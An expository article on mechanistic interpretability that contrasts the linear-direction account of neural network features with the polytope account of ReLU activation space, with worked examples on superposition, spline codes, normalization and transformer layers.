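# Polytopes and function vectors: two accounts of what a feature is in a neural network

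## Features, directions, and how they are read and steered

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, rather than from its inputs and outputs alone. Such an explanation needs to identify objects inside the network that correspond to properties such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". Researchers call such a property a feature if the network both represents it and uses it. They have not settled what sort of object carries a feature, but the usual answer is a direction, a fixed arrow in the space of the network's internal numbers. The claim that features correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of new papers using the phrase rose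 from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

Two bodies of work complicate this answer. The first concerns polytopes, the flat-sided regions that make up a network's internal space. On this account, a direction keeps its meaning only within a region or a group of similar regions. The second concerns function vectors, directions that make a language model carry out a task but do not translate into the words the model then produces.

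### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest design, each neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns the inputs (3, 1) into 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so it outputs 4 and is on. The inputs (1, 3) give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs zero and is off.

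Without the nonlinear step, adding layers would not let a network compute anything more, because any series of multiplications and additions collapses into one multiplication and one addition. The switching of neurons lets a deep network compute more than a weighted sum, but it also causes the problems with treating features as directions.

A layer with 512 neurons outputs 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. The point that a given input produces is its activation. A direction is a fixed vector in this space, or a weighted combination of neurons. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

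Most language models are transformers, and their layout is a little different. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it instead of replacing it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Each layer makes two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

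h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions by computing a weight for each position it draws on and adding in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron there, and maps the result back. The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. The formulas leave out normalization, which rescales the vector before each component processes it. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The original transformer used ReLUs in its MLPs, but many later models, including Llama 3, use a smoother gated function, so their neurons have no sharp point at which they switch on.

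### Why single neurons are poor units

The single neuron is the obvious candidate for the unit, and some neurons fit, such as those in image networks that respond to curves and little else. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats, so knowing that it is active is little help in identifying what the picture shows. In large language models, neurons with a single meaning seem to be the exception.

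There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates in the residual stream to correspond to features. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have essentially the same model with entirely different coordinates. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of coordinates matters, but features still need not line up with individual neurons.

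Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed superposition as an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. To test whether a network would use these extra directions, they trained a tiny one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

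Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading, called interference, of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along the direction of each absent neighbour. The two far directions read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving only the feature that is present. This can fail when two features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are present, the absent feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62, while features 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, so that few are present at once.

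A toy network shows that superposition can happen, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis about why neurons in large models are polysemantic. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

In the version of the linear representation hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues popularised, every feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

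h ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", whose vector could be a sum of the vectors for "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball".

This picture combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. First, a feature has the same direction wherever it occurs, so the step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman". Second, a feature can be read by taking the dot product of an activation with the feature's direction, which shows how strongly the feature is present. Third, a feature can be steered by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs, which should make the model behave as though the feature were present, or present more strongly.

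Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drew much the same distinction, noted that the relation between the claims is not clear in advance, and proved one. In their setting, a concept is a contrast between two values that can be changed on its own, such as male to female or English to French. They defined one direction from differences between output words ("queen" minus "king") and a second from differences between contexts (a sentence about "she" minus the same sentence about "he"). The word-based direction supplies the weights for reading the concept. Adding the context-based direction raises the probability of the concept and leaves independent concepts alone. In general, the two directions are different vectors. They coincide only under a particular geometry, with its own rule for which vectors count as perpendicular,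 which Park and colleagues estimated from the unembedding matrix and tested on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The proof covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find steering most effective in the middle of the network, where no such theorem applies.

A change of units helps show why reading and steering need different vectors. Suppose we multiply one coordinate of the activation space by ten and shrink the later weights to compensate, so that the model's outputs stay the same. To work as before, a steering vector must be ten times larger along that coordinate, while the weights used for reading must be ten times smaller there. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

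In the polytope account, Black and colleagues argue that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of activations, because outside that range neurons later in the network switch on or off. The work on function vectors instead raises doubt about the link between reading and steering. Adding a function vector can make the network perform a task even when reading the vector as tokens reveals nothing about the task's answers.

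Constancy fails for some features, and we can see this without polytopes. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. That counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, since its defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". They want every claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

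### Reading an activation and steering with one

The logit lens is a readout that requires no training. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and produces a ranking of tokens. For GPT-2, these rankings move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, however, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

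Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) between each layer and the unembedding. They train each map to match the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible. This corrects for layers that hold the same information in different formats, but because the maps are trained to predict the model's final output, the readout can miss the intermediate steps.

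A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that is trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Its accuracy can depend heavily on which property the researcher chooses. In OthelloGPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

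Probes require the researcher to name the property beforehand, but sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers name the entries afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. Because the entries are fixed directions, the method assumes that each feature has a fixed direction, and it splits a feature without a single direction across several entries. Mackey and colleagues trained a 28-entry autoencoder on a small network that did modular addition with two circles and also stored an ordinary linear code. Of the 28 entries, 22 tiled the surface that the circles form, and six represented the linear code.

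The Jacobian lens (2026) replaces the tuned lens's trained map with an average of the model's own Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream. Mackey and colleagues used a small adapter added to the model to erase concepts from this readout without changing the model's outputs, so "decodable" always means decodable by a stated readout.

For steering, a researcher often takes the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. A dictionary entry can also be used. Increasing the activation of one entry in Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes an S-shaped response to the size of the multiple, roughly proportional between −1 and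 1 and flatter beyond. Directions can also drift between layers or languages, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), although an imperfect direction is often good enough for steering.

### Directions that hold only locally

A feature's direction could vary across activation space but stay nearly the same within one region or among neighbouring regions. Such a feature would be globally distributed but locally aligned. "Distributed" here means spread over many regions of activation space rather than over many neurons.

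A feature's direction could be nearly constant within a small region but change across larger distances, as east does on the surface of the earth. East in Quito is almost the same direction as east fifty kilometres away. As an arrow in three-dimensional space, though, it is the opposite of east in central Sumatra, on the far side of the globe, and the average of all the easts around the equator is zero. If a network represented a feature this way, a probe fitted in one region could fail in another, and a steering vector from one region could have no effect elsewhere, or the reverse of the intended effect. A search for one direction over all the data might find a signal so weak that the researcher concluded the feature was missing.

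*Semantic Sections* (Javidnia, 2026) formally defines a feature as a family of local directions, together with maps that carry each direction into the neighbouring regions. Carrying a direction around a closed loop of regions may rotate it, in which case no single vector can represent the whole family. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) also models activations as a collection of regions, each with a few directions of its own. Both papers leave some freedom in where to draw the boundaries between regions, whereas a ReLU network has exact boundaries at the points where a neuron switches on or off.

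## How a network divides its activation space into polytopes

A ReLU neuron has one boundary. If x is the activation it receives, w its weights and b its bias, the neuron switches on or off where w·x + b passes through zero. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line, in three it is a plane, and in n it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with n − 1 dimensions. The weights determine the hyperplane's orientation, and changing the bias moves it back and forth.

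Each neuron in a layer defines a hyperplane in the same space, and together these hyperplanes cut the space into pieces called polytopes. All the points in a polytope lie on the same side of each hyperplane, so the polytope has flat sides and no dents, though it may extend to infinity.

### An example with two neurons

Two neurons are enough to show how a direction can change its effect. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and one output, y:

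h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first neuron switches on or off along the line x₁ = x₂, and the second along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The lines cross at (1, 1) and divide the plane into four polytopes. Each polytope has a two-digit code, with 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Within each polytope, the network reduces to a formula with no ReLU.

| Code (h₁, h₂) | Where it holds | Output |
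|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 2 | y = 0 |
| 10 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 2 | y = x₁ − x₂ |
| 01 | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | y = −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 |
| 11 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | y = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 |

The point (0.8, 0.4) has code 10 and gives y = 0.4. As the point is scaled up, y grows until the point reaches 1⅔ times its original length, where the second neuron switches on, and y falls from then on. Doubling the point to (1.6, 0.8) gives y = 0, and tripling it to (2.4, 1.2) gives y = −2. If the point's direction had a fixed meaning and its length measured strength, doubling the point should double the output.

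The bias makes this possible. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) pointed out that scaling up an input cannot turn a ReLU with zero bias on or off, and that this holds for any number of layers of such units. The first neuron in the example has no bias and stays on along the whole ray. If the second neuron had no bias either, the three outputs would be −2, −4 and −6, in proportion to the input.

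Steering in a fixed direction has the same problem. Increasing x₁ raises y under code 10 and lowers it at the same rate under code 11. Starting from (0.8, 0.4), adding the vector (1, 0) raises y from 0.4 to 1.0, but adding it again lowers y to 0. A researcher who tried only the first step would conclude that this direction increases y.

### Boundaries that bend

A neuron in a second layer, k = ReLU(y − 0.5), switches between off and on where y = 0.5. Under code 10 this is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, and under code 11 it is x₁ + 3x₂ = 3.5. The two lines meet at (1.25, 0.75), on the boundary of h₂, so k's boundary in the original plane is a line that bends at that point. Under codes 00 and 01, y never rises above zero, so k stays off and adds no boundary. Adding k therefore cuts two of the four polytopes in two and leaves the others whole, which makes six.

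Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that this pattern holds for all but a negligible set of weights. Inside any polytope formed by the earlier layers, a later neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Each new layer therefore makes only flat cuts through convex (dent-free) pieces, so the polytopes remain convex at any depth.

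A linear region is the largest connected area over which the network computes one affine function, and it can contain several polytopes. In the example network, k is zero in four of the six polytopes. If k is the only output, those four merge into one linear region, which is the whole plane with a wedge missing and is not convex. Hanin and Rolnick complain that the literature often conflates polytopes with linear regions. The numbers of each are usually close, because two neighbouring polytopes rarely have exactly the same affine map.

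### Spline codes

Black and colleagues use a longer version of the codes above to name the polytopes in the space of activations entering a layer L. For a given activation, they write 1 for each neuron from layer L to layer L+K that is on and 0 for each that is off. This list is the spline code of the polytope that the activation lies in.

An activation's polytope depends on which layers are included, and so on the choice of K. In the example, the first layer alone gives two-digit codes and four polytopes, and including the second layer gives three-digit codes and six. Extra layers subdivide the existing polytopes but never move or remove a boundary. For one figure, Black and colleagues counted every neuron from a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 to the class scores. The input space of that layer has 40,768 dimensions. Even a two-dimensional slice through it, passing through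 the activations for a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, contains a great many polytopes. Starting from an earlier layer would add more neurons and therefore many more boundaries.

A spline code also records a route through the network, since it lists the neurons that pass a signal on. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of digits in which they differ, is a simple measure of how far apart two routes are. For a single layer, it equals the number of boundaries that the straight line between two activations crosses, because a line can cross a hyperplane only once. For codes that cover several layers, it can be lower than the number of crossings. Along the line from (0.8, 0.4) to (2.4, 1.2), k switches on, h₂ switches on, and k switches off again. The line crosses three boundaries, but the codes at its ends, 100 and 110 (with k as the third digit), differ in only one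 digit.

### One affine map per polytope

Applying a ReLU is the same as multiplying by 1 when the neuron is on and by 0 when it is off. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, use this to write a network with one hidden layer as

y = V·D·(Wx + b) + c

Here W and b are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, V and c are those of the output, and D is a matrix with the code's ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. D is the only part, apart from x itself, that depends on the input, and it is the same for every point in a polytope. Inside the polytope we can therefore multiply everything out:

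y = (V·D·W)x + (V·D·b + c)

This is exactly one fixed matrix times x plus one fixed vector. The matrix V·D·W is the Jacobian. A deeper network has a D for each layer, but all of them are constant inside a polytope, so the network is still a single affine map there.

To find the map for a given input, one runs the network, notes which neurons are on, sets the rows of the others to zero and multiplies the weight matrices. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) does this for a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The same calculation gives the polytope's walls, because each of the six neurons contributes one inequality that the input must satisfy for that neuron to stay on or off.

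Two polytopes that share a wall normally differ in one neuron, and this limits how their maps can differ. Suppose that neuron i switches on as we cross the wall. One zero on the diagonal of D becomes a 1, and the Jacobian changes by

u·vᵀ

where v holds the weights into neuron i and u holds the weights out of it. In a deeper network, v describes how the neuron's sum depends on the input, and u describes how the neuron's output affects the final one. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of the same vector, v. Crossing the wall thus alters how the network responds to movement along v, but not how it responds to any movement perpendicular to v. The output itself does not jump. The difference between the two affine maps is u times the neuron's own sum, and that sum is zero on the wall.

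In the example, moving from code 10 to code 11 changes the Jacobian from (1, −1) to (−1, −3). The difference, (−2, −2), is the second neuron's outgoing weight, −2, times its incoming weights, (1, 1). Black and colleagues infer that neighbouring polytopes apply similar maps, provided the weights are not unusually large. This condition is needed because having rank one limits the form of the change but not its size. In the example, switching on the second neuron reverses the effect of x₁.

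### Layers as max-affine splines

Black and colleagues take their mathematics from spline theory, which studies functions assembled from simple pieces. To specify an affine spline, one normally has to list the regions and give an affine function for each. If the function is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the regions are unnecessary. One can evaluate all the affine functions at x and take the largest value:

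s(x) = max over r of (aᵣ·x + bᵣ)

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, call the maximum of several affine functions a max-affine spline and show that every continuous convex function with affine pieces has this form. The absolute value, for example, is the larger of x and −x. A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two pieces, the constant zero and w·x + b. A layer stacks one spline per neuron into a max-affine spline operator, whose output they write as A[x]x + B[x]. The brackets indicate that the matrix A and the vector B depend on x only through the region it falls in.

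A whole network is a composition of such operators, and it need not be convex. In the example, h₁ and h₂ are both max-affine, but the output y rises and then falls as x₁ increases, so y is not a maximum of affine functions. The theory needs only convex, piecewise affine operations, so it also covers convolution, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), the absolute value and the skip connections of residual networks.

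Balestriero and Baraniuk describe the rows of A[x] for an image classifier as templates, one for each class. The classifier takes the dot product of the image with each template and adds a constant to get that class's score. Unlike the templates of a linear classifier, these change from one region to another. They also propose a distance between images based on the regions the images fall in, which is similar to comparing spline codes.

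Black and colleagues credit Nair and Hinton with the first account of this geometry, in which each unit corresponds to a hyperplane and N units can create 2^N regions, each with its own linear model. Most of the work that followed used the number of regions to measure expressive power, or how complicated a function a network of a given size can compute. An exception was a 2015 study by Srivastava and colleagues, who clustered the codes of a small network that recognised handwritten digits.

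### How many polytopes there are

A network with N neurons has 2^N conceivable codes, but not every code has to correspond to a polytope. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that 2^N is an upper bound on the number of polytopes, a bound most networks cannot reach. For example, two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions. If a third line crosses them at two different points, those points split it into three segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two, for a total of seven regions rather than eight. The three lines enclose a triangle. The missing code would belong to a point on the opposite side of every line from the triangle, and no such point exists.

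For m hyperplanes in n dimensions, with no special alignment among them, Pascanu and colleagues take the count from a classical theorem by Zaslavsky:

number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of m. A layer of 100 neurons with two inputs therefore has 5,051 polytopes, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable codes. All the codes occur only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. When m is much larger than n, the number of polytopes is close to mⁿ/n!, as Hanin and Rolnick note. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and receives a 768-dimensional vector. A ReLU layer of that shape could have at most about 2^2,487 polytopes, or roughly one for every 2^585 conceivable codes.

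Depth can increase the number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues explain this as folding. A layer that computes |x₁| and |x₂| folds the plane along both axes, so all four quadrants map onto one. Any boundary the next layer adds there appears four times in the original plane, once per quadrant. If every layer folds the previous layer's output, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

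In practice, networks do not seem to fold their input space much. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of polytopes in a network with random weights has an upper bound that depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on the number of layers. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the polytopes in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. Over 20 epochs of training it dipped slightly and recovered, and it never grew exponentially. Counts stayed close to their starting values even when the networks had to memorise random data, a task on which extra regions should have helped. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a large count requires a typical neuron to switch on and off many times across the input space, which takes either very steep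 responses or very precise coordination between layers.

The polytopes are "few" only in relative terms, because the bound on their number grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, and image classifiers often have more than a thousand inputs. But a network doesn't need a different affine map for every polytope to keep much of its accuracy, as Sattelberg and colleagues showed by clustering a network's maps.

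### What survives in a transformer

Everything so far assumes activation functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. But GPT-2 uses GELU, and many later models use Swish or a gated unit, all of which are smooth.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, handle this by replacing the ones and zeros of the code with probabilities. For a neuron whose sum is u, the probability of being on is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the neuron's output is the average of its two affine pieces, weighted by that probability:

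σ(u)·u + (1 − σ(u))·0

The result is the sigmoid gated linear unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Swish adds a parameter that controls how sharp the transition is. At one extreme it becomes a ReLU, and at the other it halves its input, which is linear. With these activation functions, the boundaries between polytopes are gradual. A neuron with u = 5 is 99% on and behaves much like a ReLU, but one with u = 0.1 is only 52% on, so which side of the boundary it falls on is largely a matter of convention.

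In a ReLU network, the affine map of a polytope gives both the output at a point and the response to a small change there. With a smooth activation function, the map defined by a soft code gives the output but not the response. At u = 2, for example, the neuron is 88% on and outputs 1.76, but a slight increase in u raises the output at a rate of 1.09, not 0.88, because the probability also rises with u.

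Gated units, such as the one in Llama 3, pose a further problem because they multiply two quantities computed from the same input, only one of which passes through Swish. Replacing Swish with ReLU would restore the sharp boundaries, but an active unit would then output the product of two linear functions. This product is quadratic, so the map between the boundaries would not be affine.

Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. This changes the boundary of a ReLU neuron that has a bias from a hyperplane to a cone. Doubling the residual stream also leaves the next MLP's input unchanged, so the ray in the two-neuron example has no direct counterpart with normalization. Scaling up the stream still has an indirect effect, because the MLP's output becomes smaller relative to the stream.

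Attention is harder still, because its weights come from products of activations at different token positions. Black and colleagues list it as an open problem. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) describes a partial answer from Su and Liu. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others. For a fixed set of keys, the space of possible queries divides into flat-sided cells according to which key matches best. But the keys come from the text, so the division changes with the text.

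Within a transformer, the exact theory therefore applies only to a ReLU MLP at one token position, from its normalized input to its output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) rewrote a language model's entire computation on one given text as a set of matrices, one per input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method worked for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

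The method runs the model once and then freezes every quantity that makes it nonlinear, namely the divisor in each normalization, the sigmoid in each Swish and the attention weights. This leaves only linear operations. The resulting matrices are valid only for that input, so Golden computes new ones for each text and calls the model "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear. These matrices differ from the model's ordinary Jacobian, which failed to reproduce the output.

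An exact match at one point is a weak requirement, since for any nonzero x and any y there are many matrices that turn x into y. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own operations and have a simple structure. A few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and some of those directions translate into sensible words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "most", which was Llama's prediction, and "first". The same map holds for every activation in a polytope, whereas Golden's matrices aren't guaranteed to hold for other inputs, even nearby ones.

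### Other things called polytopes

Interpretability papers use the word "polytope" for at least two other kinds of object. One is a shape like the pentagon in the toy models of superposition, whose corners are the features' vectors, taken from the columns of the network's weight matrix. Black and colleagues stress that their polytopes are regions that activations fall into, whereas the pentagon is an arrangement of directions. Another is the polytope in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, by Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), whose corners are learned reference points. The network forces each activation to be a mixture of these points.

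The other use is in a 2025 paper by Park and others, which represents each member of a category, such as "mammal" or "bird" among animals, by a vector and treats the category as the simplex with those vectors as its corners. A simplex generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. The paper also reports perpendicular directions between levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "mammal".

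In 2025, Golechha and colleagues tested these structures against randomly chosen sets of concepts and, according to Ma and Wolfinger, found the same simplices and right angles in sets with no meaning in common. This is expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, which makes them almost perpendicular. The finding removes much of the evidence that concepts form simplices, but it does not affect the polytopes of a ReLU network, which follow from the network's arithmetic whether or not they correspond to anything meaningful.

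## The argument that features are groups of polytopes

Black and colleagues claim that polytopes are good units for describing what a network represents. Their argument starts from superposition and ends with a new definition of a feature. Some steps are theorems, and others are conjectures about how trained networks behave.

### From interference to regions

Linear algebra guarantees that features in superposition interfere with one another, but a threshold can remove the interference. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a car neuron in the next layer adds A and B and subtracts 1.5. A car wheel sets both A and B to 1, so the result is 0.5 and the car neuron switches on. A clock face sets only A to 1, so the result is −0.5 and the car neuron stays off.

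The argument assumes that large networks rely heavily on thresholds to keep features apart. As evidence, Black and colleagues cite polysemantic neurons and the fact that large networks far outperform equivalent linear models. This difference in performance shows that nonlinearities matter, but they might matter mainly for computing new features rather than for silencing interference.

In a linear network without biases, doubling a hidden activation doubles every class score, so the winning class stays the same. In a ReLU network, doubling can push later neurons across their thresholds, as in the two-neuron example, and this changes the direction of the activation in later layers. This is mathematically possible, but only experiments can show how often it happens at the activation sizes that ordinary inputs produce.

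Biases alone can change the predicted class, so a change of class does not prove that a neuron has switched. Suppose that within one polytope the score for "cat" is x and the score for "dog" is 0.5x + 1. At x = 1 "dog" scores higher, 1.5 to 1, and at x = 3 "cat" scores higher, 3 to 2.5, although the affine map is the same at both points. Within a polytope, adding a given vector changes the output by the same amount from any starting point, as long as the result is still inside the polytope.

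Black and colleagues conclude from the effects of scaling that a direction has a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which it stands for its feature. Some readers thought the scaling test unfair, since nobody should expect a direction to keep its meaning far outside the network's usual range. Black and colleagues agree, and say that the existence of such a range is a central reason for looking at polytopes. They object that the direction view does not specify the range, so researchers cannot tell in advance where a direction will stop standing for its feature.

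A ReLU network provably applies a single affine map inside each polytope, so the polytope's boundaries set exact limits on where that map holds. But single polytopes are far too small and numerous to serve as features, so the argument also depends on the network behaving similarly in nearby polytopes.

Black and colleagues suggest comparing two polytopes by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the difference between their matrices. When one neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off, this norm is the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. Switching one neuron with very large weights could therefore change the matrix more than switching a hundred ordinary ones, so the claim that polytopes with similar spline codes have similar maps holds only "in expectation".

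If nearby polytopes apply similar maps, a network can treat two inputs alike by sending their activations to nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations". They compare single polytopes to atoms and the groups to molecules.

This last step is the most speculative, because points that share a map need not share a meaning. A linear classifier has a single polytope, so it applies the same map to every picture, yet it can tell cats from dogs. The argument therefore also has to rely on points being close together. Black and colleagues argue that networks are approximately smooth functions, so they treat the points in a small enough region alike, and those points probably mean similar things. This would explain why searching for the nearest activations finds similar items. But the same reasoning applies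 to any smooth function, with or without polytopes.

Under this definition of a feature, explaining a network means tracking how it moves regions around, which Black and colleagues call representational flow. Two pictures of cats may lie far apart in the input space, and the network has to bring them together in a later layer by applying different maps to the polytopes they fall in. It also has to separate inputs that lie close together but differ in meaning. The network can also transform two activations differently when they have the same direction but different lengths, which a description in terms of directions alone would miss.

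### A strong and a weak version

In what Black and colleagues call the "strong" version of their account, even the directions most likely to have a single meaning cross many boundaries and may change their meaning with size, so no direction has a stable meaning. In the weak version, a direction keeps its meaning within a range, which may be wide. The paper's argument needs only the weak version. Black and colleagues write that their view "does not preclude linear features", because all or most of the routes through a network may share a feature's direction.

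A direction that keeps its meaning across many polytopes is evidence against the strong version but is compatible with the weak one. If it keeps its meaning for every activation the network produces, the weak version is still true but useless, because the direction alone describes the feature completely and much more briefly.

Black and colleagues recognise this risk. They write that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and must offer more predictive power to justify the added difficulty. They are "not sure" whether the gains are large enough, and they say the approach might offer relatively little if networks use mainly linear representations.

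Lee and colleagues' complaint about the weak linear representation hypothesis applies here too. "Some features are directions" and "directions hold within a range" can both be true of the same network, and neither is easy to refute. To make their disagreement testable, the two sides would have to pick a feature and a layer, measure how far an activation can move before the direction stops working, and check whether ordinary inputs move it that far.

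### Normalization

Because of normalization, training a transformer should favour features whose meaning depends only on direction. Normalization divides the residual stream by a number that depends on everything in it, so a feature's size after rescaling depends on which other features are present, and the model cannot easily control this. If meaning depended on size, unrelated features could push an activation into a polytope with a different meaning.

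When a reader raised this objection, the authors called it reasonable and said they had not thought much about normalization. They replied that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are cones that extend to infinity, and rescaling never moves an activation out of its cone, so a polytope is essentially a set of directions. They also noted that each layer remains nonlinear after normalization, so an explanation of the network probably still has to deal with the nonlinearities.

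A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, turns the objection into a positive claim about GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm as its form of normalization. The claim is most likely to hold when the residual stream contains a single direction, since rescaling then removes all differences in size. When other features are present, changing the strength of one also changes the direction of the whole vector. Suppose a feature has strength a along one axis and the other features contribute 1 along a perpendicular axis. Rescaled to length 1, the vector is (0.71, 0.71) when a = 1 and (0.95, 0.32) when a = 3. This change in direction can move the vector across polytope boundaries even if they all pass through the origin.

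A model may also be able to preserve information about size. If one component of the residual stream is very large and nearly constant, it largely determines the divisor, so the divisor barely changes between inputs and the other features keep their relative sizes. Some GPT-2 models may have such a component, but it is a guess that they use it for this purpose.

Conjecture, the company behind the polytope paper, also produced *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, which describes both directions and polytopes as "unhelpful, or even harmful" for understanding what normalization does to a network's representations. Normalization is another nonlinear step, and neither theory was designed to account for it.

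### What polytopes add to directions

Polytopes exist even in a network with random weights, and directions exist in every activation space, so the existence of either is no evidence that it carries meaning. That evidence has to come from the effects of training. Black and colleagues therefore predict where polytope boundaries will lie in a trained network, and researchers can use an untrained network as a control.

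Supporters of the direction view also object that they never assumed networks were linear. In their view, one layer has interpretable directions, and a nonlinear step then produces new interpretable directions in the next layer. Researchers can work out how this step turns old features into new ones, as they have done for small networks that perform modular addition.

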